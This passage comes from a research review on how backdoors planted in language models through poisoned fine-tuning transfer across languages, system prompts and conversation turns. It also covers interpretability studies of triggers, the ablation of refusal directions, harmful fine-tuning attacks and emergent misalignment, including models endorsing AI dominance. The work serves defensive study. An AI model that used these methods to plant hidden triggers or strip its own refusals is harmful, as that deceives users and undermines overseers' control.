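The correlation may arise because the model has to treat the text as a sentiment problem before it can give either the right answer or the attacker's. But the fine-tuning data also contained clean examples in the same format as the poisoned ones, so a new prompt that resembles the training prompt might raise both accuracy and ASR. This alone could produce the correlation. Comparing the ASR with each prompt's accuracy on the original model would help separate the two explanations. High accuracy doesn't guarantee transfer. In the 14-class task, GPT-Neo 2.7B classified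 87% of clean texts correctly, but its ASR was only 9%.

### New tasks and ordinary conversation

Poisoned instruction tuning can also affect tasks absent from the poisoned data. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) used the task instruction as the trigger and found that the poisoned models' behaviour transferred to 15 generative datasets without further training. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024) report in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* that Wan and colleagues (2023) backdoored instruction-tuned models on classification tasks such as sentiment analysis.

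The GPT-4o test closest to ordinary conversation used UltraChat, a public collection of instructional conversations. He et al. used 2,000 items from it to test backdoors that had already transferred across languages. For refusals in the user's language, the attack success rate was 99.9% after French poisoning and 98.1% after Chinese poisoning. For brand insertion, it was 99.3% and 98.5%, respectively.

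So the backdoor works on requests from a different source, but it is unclear how much the format changed, because He and colleagues don't specify whether the prompts contained whole conversations or only the opening messages. If they contained only the opening messages, GPT-4o would have received single requests that ended with the trigger, much as in training. He and colleagues don't report a false activation rate for this test or their other GPT tests.

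### System prompts and chat templates

Much of the direct evidence on system prompts comes from attempts to protect models from theft. A fingerprint is a harmless backdoor that lets a model's owner prove ownership. The owner trains the model to give an unusual reply to a secret question, then sends that question to a service that may be running a stolen copy. The question is the trigger and the reply is the payload. The service chooses its own system prompt, so the fingerprint has to work with a prompt the owner doesn't know.

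In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) tested seven system prompts. The mildest was "You are a helpful AI assistant." Others made the model talk like a pirate, begin every answer with "ANSWER:", or refuse any question that wasn't about the weather.

Two existing fingerprints became much less reliable under some system prompts in these tests on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters, instruction-tuned). Instructional Fingerprinting worked well with no system prompt and with the mildest one. The probability of its expected reply fell below 4% when the system prompt added that the assistant always answers courteously, and below 0.01% with the other prompts. Scalable Fingerprinting's success rate fell from 100% with the mildest prompt to below 10% with instructions about style.

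Russinovich and colleagues found a similar problem with their own method. When they left varied system prompts out of the training data, the pirate and weather prompts disabled the fingerprint in every model they tested.

The backdoor may have activated in some of these failures. Russinovich and colleagues count a reply only if it begins with the expected words, so a model that follows the system prompt by writing "ANSWER:" before the secret reply would fail the test even though its backdoor had activated. BLOOM's Spanish refusals of French requests raised the same problem. A polite opening phrase could have a similar effect under the courteous prompt, but the published probabilities don't show how often this happened.

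Training with varied system prompts largely solved the problem. When the secret questions were strings of random tokens, the expected reply had a probability above 99% under all seven prompts. For natural-sounding questions, the average probability was 82.8%. Secret replies also appeared after other questions, but in fewer than 1% of cases. The improvement resembles BLOOM's after poisoning in two languages, since in both cases varied training examples make it harder for the model to tie the payload to a single setting. An attacker could presumably vary the system prompts in poisoned data too.

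The evidence on chat templates is less direct. When Russinovich and colleagues trained a model using Scalable Fingerprinting with its chat-template option on, the method's success rate under the altered system prompts rose from below 10% to about 90%. However, the model no longer reliably followed system prompts on ordinary requests, which an owner might notice. This experiment changed the template used in training, so it can't show whether a backdoor planted in one template works in another.

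In another experiment, Russinovich and colleagues planted the fingerprint in a base version of Llama 3 using templates from three model families, then fine-tuned the model on new data with a different prompt format. After the first round of fine-tuning, they needed two natural-sounding questions to have a 99% chance of two correct replies, but 270 under the "ANSWER:" system prompt. The effect of the template alone remains unknown, because the fine-tuning changed the model as well as the format, and the owner could adjust the prompt format when asking the questions.

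Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, compared the same two existing methods with a new one on three instruction-tuned models. The table gives the percentage of five attempts in which they detected each fingerprint. Each cell lists the figures for Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), in that order.

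| What the system prompt asks for | Instructional Fingerprinting | Scalable Fingerprinting | Fingerprint triggered by French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the user's query | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Reason before answering | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Name the company running the service | 0 / 20 / 100 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Reply in English | 100 / 80 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

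These system prompts are all short, and none gives the model an unusual role, but Scalable Fingerprinting failed under every one of them in the two larger models. Instructional Fingerprinting, by contrast, did best in the largest model, so model size doesn't predict robustness to a new system prompt in these results.

Gloaguen and colleagues' result for Instructional Fingerprinting in Llama 3.1 is much better than Russinovich and colleagues' result for Llama 3. The two studies used different system prompts and model versions, and Gloaguen and colleagues required only one correct reply to eight questions. This lenient standard can explain only part of the difference. If each question had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of the eight would succeed about 28% of the time, well short of 100%.

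The new method's trigger is any request in French. Its payload is a watermark, a slight preference for tokens on the owner's secret list. Readers can't see this preference, but the owner can detect it statistically. Gloaguen and colleagues combine the evidence from 1,000 replies, so the 100% in the table isn't comparable with an ASR of 100%, because the watermark can be detected in every attempt without being clear in each reply. For example, suppose that half of all tokens would be on the list by chance, and that the watermark raises this to 51%. One reply of 200 tokens would then be only about 0.3 standard deviations above chance, but 1,000 such replies together would be about 9 standard deviations above it.

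*BEAT* (2025) tested a malicious backdoor under a milder change to the system prompt. The backdoored model, Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters), controls an agent that acts on what it sees, and a particular object in view triggers the payload. After a GPT model reworded the system prompt, keeping its meaning and all its important details, the ASR was 65.9%, which the paper describes as only slightly reduced. Rewording the prompt did not change the trigger, which is an object in an image, so this result may not apply to a trigger sentence that has to compete with other text.

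### Several turns of conversation

To test whether a backdoor transfers from single-turn to multi-turn prompts, a researcher would plant it using single requests and then put the trigger in, for example, the fifth message of a conversation. Several multi-turn studies instead train on conversations and make a feature of the conversation part of the trigger.

Hao and colleagues built a backdoor meant to activate only after the user has raised two particular topics in different turns. Its attack success rate exceeded 90% on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. *CTCC* (2025) uses a related idea to fingerprint models, with a trigger that depends on how several turns relate to each other. In Zhang, Guan and colleagues' *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word in the model's own previous reply, which the user elicits by asking a harmless question.

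Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate between 84% and 100% on four models, counting only conversations in which the trigger word had appeared. The user can't always activate the backdoor, because the harmless question produced that word in only 22% to 65% of cases. At the lowest poisoning rate, 5%, multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate between 22% and 56%.

*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by format alone, which activates at a particular turn of the conversation. A model might confuse a late turn with a long prompt, so one experiment varied the length of the conversation independently of the turn number. A DeepSeek model produced the payload at the ninth turn whether the preceding conversation was short, medium or long. At the eighth turn, it mostly behaved normally even after a long conversation.

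This precision depended on training against false activations. In experiments on a Qwen model, the attack success rate stayed above 99% whichever parts of the training objective were left out. The score for normal behaviour without the trigger was 97.44% when the part that penalises false activations was left out, but 5.61% when the part that rewards clean behaviour was left out too. A backdoor planted at one turn may therefore spread to other turns unless training prevents it. However, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 0.717 to 0.486, so some of the change may be general damage to the model.

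All these backdoors were trained on multi-turn conversations, so they provide little evidence about whether a refusal trained on single-turn Spanish requests would still appear at the fifth message of a conversation.

### Changing the language and the format together

Some multilingual experiments change the format along with the language without separating the two effects. In Beniwal and colleagues' tests, for example, the label words seem to change with the language, which may explain some of Aya's failures. The UltraChat test may also change both, if He and colleagues used the conversations in English.

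Gloaguen and colleagues trained their models to watermark French text and leave other text unchanged. When the system prompt ordered replies in English, the models answered French requests mostly in English, and the watermark was weaker but still detectable. A French request could therefore activate the payload even when the reply was in English, although the trigger itself stayed in French.

None of these experiments tests changes of language and format both separately and together. For the Spanish refusal backdoor, this would take four sets of prompts, with Spanish and French requests each written in the training format and in a new one. Suppose the ASR is 100% for Spanish in the training format, 90% when only the language changes and 80% when only the format changes. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the ASR with both changes should be about 72%. A much lower figure would suggest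 that combining the changes causes failures that neither change causes alone.

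## What happens inside the model

Attack success rates show when a backdoor activates, but not how a backdoor planted in Spanish and Indonesian also works in French. The usual explanation is that the model represents the Spanish and French versions of the trigger in much the same way, so what it learned about one also applies to the other. There is good evidence that models share some representations across languages, but whether translated triggers work through them is much less certain.

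### The proposed path

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers at each step are the model's activations. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream at the final position to predict the next token.

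Suppose a model with poisoned Spanish and Indonesian data receives a French request that ends with "J'aime bien ce sujet." The usual explanation has four steps:

1. Early layers combine the tokens of the French sentence.
2. In the middle layers, the activations come to resemble those for "Me gusta este tema.", because the two sentences mean the same thing. This is the shared representation.
3. Instruction tuning has tied that representation to the payload, so the model moves towards a refusal.
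4. Late layers turn this into words, in French because the request is in French.

Some of BLOOM's failures seem to occur at particular steps. In German prompts, the English trigger could produce the hateful sentence but the German trigger never did, which suggests that step 2 failed. BLOOM also responded to French requests with refusals in Spanish, which suggests that step 4 failed. A fixed trigger can skip step 2.

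The path is still only one possibility. If the model had learned to refuse after any irrelevant remark, the representation shared across languages would be something like "irrelevant remark" rather than the trigger's meaning.

### A refusal direction common to several languages

Some of the best evidence for shared representations across languages concerns ordinary refusals of harmful requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that models often share these representations and use English as an intermediate step. The paper tests whether refusal works the same way in 14 languages.

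For each language, they averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, at a given layer and position, and subtracted:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. They repeated this for every layer and several positions, and kept the direction whose removal reduced refusals most. To remove a direction from an activation $x$, they computed

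$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} x$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. If $\hat{r}$ pointed along the first of two axes, for example, the activation (3, 2) would become (0, 2). This is a causal test. If the model stops refusing after the change, its refusals depended on that direction.

Removing the direction computed from English made the models answer harmful requests in every language tested. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect. In three models from different families, removing any one of them raised the share of harmful requests answered to around 90% or more in all the languages where the model normally refuses reliably.

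A model can use the same refusal direction across languages and still detect harmful requests less reliably in some of them. Before that direction was removed, Llama 3.1 answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that models often fail to separate harmful from harmless requests outside English, which leaves the refusal signal weak.

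*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) with three languages that have less training data. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered. For comparison, it normally answered 4.9% of those in English.

| Language | Requests in this language, model unchanged | Requests in this language, English direction added | English requests, this language's direction removed |
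|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 93 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 6 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 33 |

The Belarusian direction works almost as well as the English one, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. But the failures don't show that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for Bashkir, because if it answers nearly nine in ten harmful Bashkir requests, the difference between the two averages reflects little refusal.

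The results from adding the English refusal direction are more informative about the proposed path. This direction was computed from English prompts, yet adding it more than halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model seldom refuses by itself. Ivanova stresses that the effect is only partial. The model seems able to refuse in Bashkir when the direction is added, but a harmful Bashkir request usually fails to activate that direction. BLOOM's failure with the German trigger looked similar. Adding a direction can also garble a model's replies, so some of the drop in compliance may not come from proper refusals.

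These experiments mainly support the later steps of the path, and neither study used a backdoored model. A model with a planted refusal might use its ordinary refusal direction or a different one. Removing the ordinary direction and then testing triggered French prompts would show which one it uses.

### Plots of BLOOM's hidden states

He and colleagues examined the backdoored model's activations at the last token of each triggered prompt. They plotted them using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They compared prompts in a poisoned language that produced the payload with prompts in an unpoisoned language, some of which produced it and some of which did not. The unpoisoned-language prompts that produced the payload lay closer to the poisoned-language prompts than those that did not, and He and colleagues present this as the reason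 the backdoor transfers.

The plot fits the proposed path, but it could look much the same if the path were wrong. The last token of the prompt comes just before the reply, so its activations, at least in the later layers, must contain information about that reply. Prompts that lead to the same reply may lie close together for that reason alone. He and colleagues don't say which layer they plotted, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

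Language is another confound, because transfer succeeded mostly in the languages that BLOOM's pretraining was meant to include, and many of the failures were in other languages. BLOOM may represent German prompts differently from Spanish ones whether or not they contain a trigger. Plotting the same prompts without the trigger would help check this. Russian prompts would provide another check, because the hateful sentence appeared in response to only about half of those with the trigger. If the Russian prompts that produced the sentence lay closer to the poisoned languages than those that didn't, language couldn't explain the difference.

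### Embeddings and information flow in the X-BAT study

In their X-BAT study, Beniwal and colleagues looked for signs of transfer in Aya and Gemma by plotting the models' embeddings (activations that represent a whole prompt) in two dimensions. It is difficult to draw a conclusion from the plots because their captions link the same pattern to opposite outcomes. In one caption, the triggered prompts "spread out" after Hindi poisoning, which supposedly keeps the backdoor within one language. In another, they spread out after the poisoning of all six languages, which supposedly makes the backdoor work across languages.

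The published distances for Aya, which are easier to check, compare the model before and after Beniwal and colleagues planted the trigger "cf" in all six languages. If this had given the trigger a shared representation that dominated the embeddings, triggered prompts in different languages should have moved closer together. Instead, their average distance, calculated here from the published figures, rose from 10.1 to 11.6. Prompts without the trigger moved apart by a similar amount, from 9.5 to 10.7. This isn't strong evidence against a shared representation either, because one short trigger might account for only a small part of each embedding.

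They also used a tool that traces the main routes by which information from each token reaches the prediction. In three examples from Gemma, the routes bypassed the trigger, and they took this as a sign of a concealed backdoor. But two of the examples may not contain a working backdoor at all:

- One uses "schuhe", the trigger with which Gemma had probably stopped classifying properly.
- One, from a model poisoned in Spanish, uses the Devanagari spelling of "cf", which hardly ever worked after English or Italian poisoning.

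The third example, with "cf" in both the English training data and an English prompt, is a fairer test. If the trigger changed the label there, information about it must have reached the final position, so a map that leaves out the trigger doesn't show every route. Like the plots of BLOOM's hidden states, these analyses only observe the model, and finding out which activations affect the label requires changing them.

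### A backdoor that switches language

Researchers have made such changes in Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors in the pretraining data. The Latin-sounding phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes English text continue in French, and a different phrase makes it continue in German. The three studies described here come from largely the same group of researchers in Paris, so they do not independently confirm each other.

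Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger, a similar phrase that had no planted effect. They then replaced one attention head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first word of a French continuation became:

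$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a(x)) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with the fake trigger, $x$ is the prompt with the real trigger, $a$ is the head's output and $y$ is the first token of the continuation. A large $\Delta$ means the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one.

They repeated the test without any triggers, comparing French passages with English ones to find the heads that normally carry information about the output language. They then compared the ten strongest heads from each test. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads appeared in both lists (Jaccard indices of 0.18 to 0.43), far more than chance would produce. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish passages, though Gaperon has no triggers for those languages. The backdoor therefore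 seems to reuse parts of the model that already help choose the output language.

The overlap doesn't prove that the switch depends on these heads. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German continuations, but the two larger models were hardly affected in French. The researchers suggest that the large amount of French training gave the models other ways to control French output.

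### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They corrupted the trigger's tokens, restored activations from an uncorrupted run one part at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French came back:

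- In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads together gather information about the trigger at the final position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
- In the middle layers, the signal stays at that position, and no MLP adds to it.
- In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into French words. Restoring this part alone recovers about 62% of the effect.

They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish French from English text using the activations at a single layer. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. But when English text ended with the trigger, they classified it as English through most of the middle and late layers and as French only at the very end.

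Replacing the activations at the final position with those from a corrupted run removed at least about 95% of the switch at every layer tested. The replacement sometimes made the output nonsensical, so part of the effect could be general damage to the model's processing.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that normally distinguishes French from English. This conclusion is less certain than the failure of the probes, because in layers 16 to 29, where the signal was hardest to detect, they could not find a stable French-English direction to compare it with. They also trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences.

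Given this result, if a probe trained on the Spanish trigger failed to detect the French one, the model might still be using a representation shared by both triggers.

The Latin phrase also usually works as a trigger when its three words are reordered. Five of the six possible orders triggered the switch at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order did so 69.8% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens that make up the words nearly always prevented the switch.

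### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

A probe can also detect something that the model doesn't use. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied this difference with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, and $h_j$ is its strength. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so each activation is a sum of only a few features. The researchers could remove a feature from the activations on triggered prompts or add it to the activations on ordinary ones.

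In the 8-billion-parameter model, features at layer 15 separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. Some features in the residual stream affected the language switch, but those in the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP had almost no effect. For French, removing the selected features reduced the switch from 82% of triggered prompts to 3%, and adding one of them made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. These are the best results from a large search over autoencoder training settings, so a typical autoencoder would do worse.

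Removing the features selected for the German trigger reduced the rate of switching to German from 92% to zero, but adding them had no effect. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German for a single feature to start the switch. That can't be the whole explanation, because one feature from another autoencoder, trained without any triggered text, made 93% of ordinary prompts continue in German.

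In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features detected both the French and German triggers in 13 of the 27 layers suitable for comparison, but no feature in the 1-billion-parameter model detected both. Larger models might therefore share more of a backdoor's mechanism between triggers, which would fit the greater transfer in larger versions of BLOOM. But both triggers are Latin-sounding phrases, and the comparison text contained no similar phrases that weren't triggers, so a shared feature might only detect unusual Latin. Training on the 24-billion-parameter model didn't work reliably, so there is no third size to compare.

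### Why Gaperon is indirect evidence

Gaperon supports part of the proposed path. A trigger can activate parts of a model that already serve ordinary purposes, so the attacker doesn't have to teach the model a separate way of producing the payload. This makes it more plausible that a model trained on Spanish refusals could use its existing French ability to write a refusal in French.

These experiments used Gaperon's fixed trigger phrases without translating them, so the model never had to connect two sentences with the same meaning. The payload is a change of language, so it is unsurprising that the backdoor uses the heads that handle language. A refusal backdoor might instead use the components that normally produce refusals.

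The backdoors also came from pretraining. Instruction tuning uses far less data and starts with a model that already has many connections between languages, so it might attach a payload to those connections differently. Kulumba and colleagues warn that backdoors from fine-tuning, or with other payloads, may not work the same way.

### An experiment on a translated trigger

Researchers can test the path only in a model whose activations they can change, so no one outside OpenAI can use GPT-4o, although it showed the strongest transfer. BLOOM fine-tuned on poisoned Spanish and Indonesian data would be suitable, and a backdoor that makes the model refuse in the user's language would test all four steps.

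The first task is to isolate the meaning of the trigger. A researcher could take $n$ Spanish requests $x_i$, add either the trigger sentence $t$ or a remark about the weather $c$, and average the difference in activations $h_\ell$ at the last token in layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_\ell(x_i \oplus t) - h_\ell(x_i \oplus c)\right]$$

In the backdoored model, this vector would also reflect the upcoming refusal, the same problem that affects the plots of BLOOM's hidden states. The researcher should therefore compute it in a clean model, made from the same version of BLOOM with the same instruction tuning but no poisoned data. In that model, the trigger is just a friendly remark, so the vector should mostly reflect the difference between liking the topic and talking about the weather.

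The next step is to use this Spanish vector on French prompts. The proposed path makes these predictions for the middle layers:

| Model | French request ends with | Change to the activations | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | remark about the weather | none | useful answer |
| Backdoored | remark about the weather | add the Spanish vector | refusal in French |
| Backdoored | translated trigger | remove the Spanish vector | useful answer |
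| Backdoored | remark about the weather | add a random vector of the same length | useful answer |
| Clean | remark about the weather | add the Spanish vector | useful answer |

The first row shows whether the model refuses after any remark. If it does, the rest of the experiment would provide little evidence about meaning. The last row shows whether the poison tied the vector to refusal. It would also be sensible to confirm first that the vector causes refusals on Spanish prompts, since activations from the clean model might not work in the backdoored one. If the vector caused refusals in Spanish but not in French, the two languages would probably not share the representation that the backdoor uses.

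A further test could use German prompts on the version of BLOOM whose payload is the hateful sentence. The German translation of the trigger never worked on that model. If adding the Spanish vector to German prompts produced the hateful sentence, the link to the payload would be intact, and the German trigger would have failed because it didn't reach the shared representation.

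## What instruction tuning generalises, and why

Fine-tuning a model in one language often changes its behaviour in others, with or without a backdoor. It can improve the model's performance on a task it wasn't trained on in those languages, and it can also make the model more harmful in them. Most of these cases involve no trigger, so they help show how much of a backdoor's transfer depends on the trigger and how much would happen without one.

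### Useful training in one language

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) cites *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2023) for the finding that tuning a model only on English can also make it competent in other languages. It is less clear exactly what transfers.

Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in six Arabic dialects. Each question came with a passage and four answers, and the model had to give the number of the right one. They tested the models on 100 questions in each of six other languages, three related to Arabic (Amharic, Hebrew and Maltese) and three unrelated (Japanese, Korean and French). The table gives the accuracy (%) of three of the models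 before and after the Arabic training; guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Amharic | Hebrew | Maltese | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 → 52 | 41 → 85 | 32 → 73 | 55 → 84 | 56 → 88 | 58 → 91 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27 → 50 | 66 → 91 | 29 → 73 | 69 → 89 | 78 → 91 | 82 → 89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 → 55 | 87 → 88 | 85 → 86 | 93 → 94 | 90 → 90 | 91 → 91 |

Models that started badly improved in every language, whether or not it was related to Arabic, and models that started well hardly changed. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training mainly taught the models how to answer in the required format. The scores before training support this. The larger GPT-OSS model got only 58% of the French questions right, compared with 91% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and poor French is unlikely to explain so low a score. Letting the models reason before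 answering also helped the same models by similar amounts.

The task made transfer easier because the instruction at the top of the prompt stayed in Arabic in every test and the answer was always a digit. The models never had to recognise a translated instruction. The training also couldn't supply knowledge a model lacked. Both GPT-OSS models ended at about 90% in French but only about 50% in Amharic.

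A backdoor might spread in a similar way. The model can already refuse in French, so poisoned Spanish examples only have to affect when it refuses.

### Harmful training in one language

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, studied a fine-tuning attack that uses no trigger. They fine-tuned two models that normally refuse harmful requests, Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), for one epoch on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. All 100 examples were in one language. They then measured the violation rate, the share of harmful test requests that drew a reply which two automatic evaluators both judged harmful.

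The table gives the violation rates (%) for Qwen2 after English training. The last column comes from a further experiment, explained below, in which Poppi and colleagues copied only some of the changed weights into the original model.

| Test language | Original model | After English training | Shared weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 50.8 | 31.7 |
| Italian | 6.1 | 50.2 | 22.5 |
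| Chinese | 0.0 | 48.6 | 20.0 |
| Bengali | 9.0 | 40.0 | 29.8 |
| Arabic | 3.4 | 42.5 | 23.8 |

The harmful behaviour therefore spread widely from very little data, but the training also did other damage. Qwen2's Bengali score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 50.5% to 42.0%, although Poppi and colleagues describe the models' general ability as comparable to before. If guessing scores 25%, Qwen2 lost about a third of its advantage over guessing on this test.

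To find out why the behaviour spread, they gave each weight an importance score:

$$\left|(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_{\text{original}}} \mathcal{L}(x)\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on a harmful example $x$. A weight scores highly if training changed it a lot and that change strongly affects how well the model predicts the harmful reply. They scored the weights separately on examples in each of five languages and kept the top 20% for each language. After English training, 45.8% of Qwen2's top weights were the same in all five languages, which is about 9% of the weights they scored. Copying these shared weights into the original model produced the violation rates in the last column.

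Poppi and colleagues conclude that the models contain safety-related weights that don't depend on language. The copying experiment is good evidence that one set of weights can affect refusals in several languages. The overlap is weaker evidence, because the examples in the five languages were translations of one another. The harmless examples used for comparison came from a different dataset, so some of the overlap could come from shared subject matter. Comparing the top weights for harmless examples across languages would help to show how much of it does.

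When Poppi and colleagues froze the shared weights and repeated the English training, the model still learned to comply using other weights. Copying the new shared set into the original model gave violation rates between 16.2% and 30.8%.

### Misalignment learned from English

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) gives the example that a model trained only on insecure code may endorse AI dominance or extremist politics.

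*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested whether emergent misalignment transfers across languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text, then tested the models in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, to varying degrees. The researchers also found what seems to be a common direction for misalignment in the models' activations, and transfer was strongest in the languages whose representations overlapped most with it.

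This is a correlation over only eight languages, and a language the model knows well might score highly on both measures. Small models' replies are also hard to score. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* examines "language confusion" in a Tiny Aya model given harmful prompts that mix languages. About 30% of the model's replies were confused before fine-tuning, and about 44–45% after fine-tuning on English. The ICML study may have used clearer prompts, but a confused reply can hide misalignment or be mistaken for it.

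The spread also seems to depend on how the model represented the test prompts before the harmful training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on a prompt before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its reply would be afterwards. Researchers could usefully run a similar test on backdoors, measuring how alike a clean model's representations are for the Spanish trigger and its translations, then checking whether this predicts where the backdoor transfers.

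Prompts can differ from the training data in subject and task as well as language. Askin and colleagues varied the subject (medicine, finance or sport) separately from the task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring is more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone in finance than when summarising a medical text. If backdoors spread in the same way, tests that use translated prompts with the same task as the poisoned examples might overstate how far the backdoor spreads.

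### Three explanations of backdoor transfer

The backdoor experiments leave three possible explanations for the transfer. The model may have learned a rule about the trigger's meaning. It may rely on surface features that the training and test prompts share, either exact tokens or a looser similarity, such as an odd sentence at the end. Or it may have become generally more inclined to produce the payload, with the trigger only adding to this tendency.

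*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) gives a reason to take seriously the idea that models learn a broad tendency. General misalignment fitted the training data better than a narrow version did and was more robust to perturbation. The models learned the narrow version only when the researchers added a penalty to the training objective.

The ASR alone can't separate a precise rule from a broad tendency. Suppose that the probability of the payload in language $l$ is

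$$P(\text{payload}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_l + 8 s_l)}}$$

where $a_l$ is the general tendency to show the payload in that language and $s_l$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model detects the trigger. The numbers here are invented. A model with $a_l = -5$ that detects the French trigger fully ($s_l = 1$) has an ASR of about 95%. A model with $a_l = -1$ that only half detects it ($s_l = 0.5$) has exactly the same ASR. Without a trigger, the first shows the payload on 0.7% of French prompts and the second on 27%.

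The next table sets out what each explanation predicts. "Yes" means that the payload should appear.

| Added to the prompt | Rule about meaning | Exact tokens | Any odd addition | Broad tendency | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated trigger | yes | no | yes | yes | Worked in GPT-4o, and in most of the languages BLOOM supports after two-language poisoning; erratic elsewhere |
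| Paraphrased trigger | yes | no, unless words overlap | yes | yes | Worked in GPT-4o, but every version kept "this topic" |
| Fixed sentence | yes | yes | yes | yes | Worked widely in BLOOM, except when refusals had to match the user's language |
| Fixed token "cf" | no prediction | yes | yes | yes | From almost no transfer to almost complete transfer in Gemma |
| "cf" in another script | no prediction | no | yes | yes | Almost never worked in Gemma |
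| Unrelated remark | no | no | yes | yes | Not reported for translated triggers |
| Nothing | no | no | no | sometimes | No rates from He and colleagues or Beniwal and colleagues |

Gemma's behaviour with the trigger "cf" is consistent with matching exact tokens. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the trigger's spread across languages to "shared embedding spaces" and "aligned representations", but a model can recognise the same token in two languages without connecting any meanings. Token matching can't, however, explain how a backdoor planted in Spanish and Indonesian reached Chinese through a translated sentence.

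The respelled version of "cf" happens to be a useful control. It almost never worked, so neither a general tendency to give the wrong label nor a reaction to any strange insertion can explain the transfer in Gemma.

BLOOM's response to translated triggers is harder to explain. Its training included clean examples in all twelve languages, which makes a broad tendency unlikely. But few of those examples would have ended in an irrelevant remark, so BLOOM may have been reacting to any odd addition. This can't explain the sports trigger, which had no added sentence, although the sports prompts had surface features of their own.

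A broad tendency is harder to rule out in GPT-4o, because its fine-tuning data had no clean examples outside the poisoned language.

### Does bad behaviour spread further than safety training?

Harmful training in English affected every language in Poppi and colleagues' table, but safety training in English often protects other languages poorly. Poppi and colleagues cite Shen et al. (2024), who found that training a model to refuse harmful requests in English generalised badly even to Mandarin Chinese.

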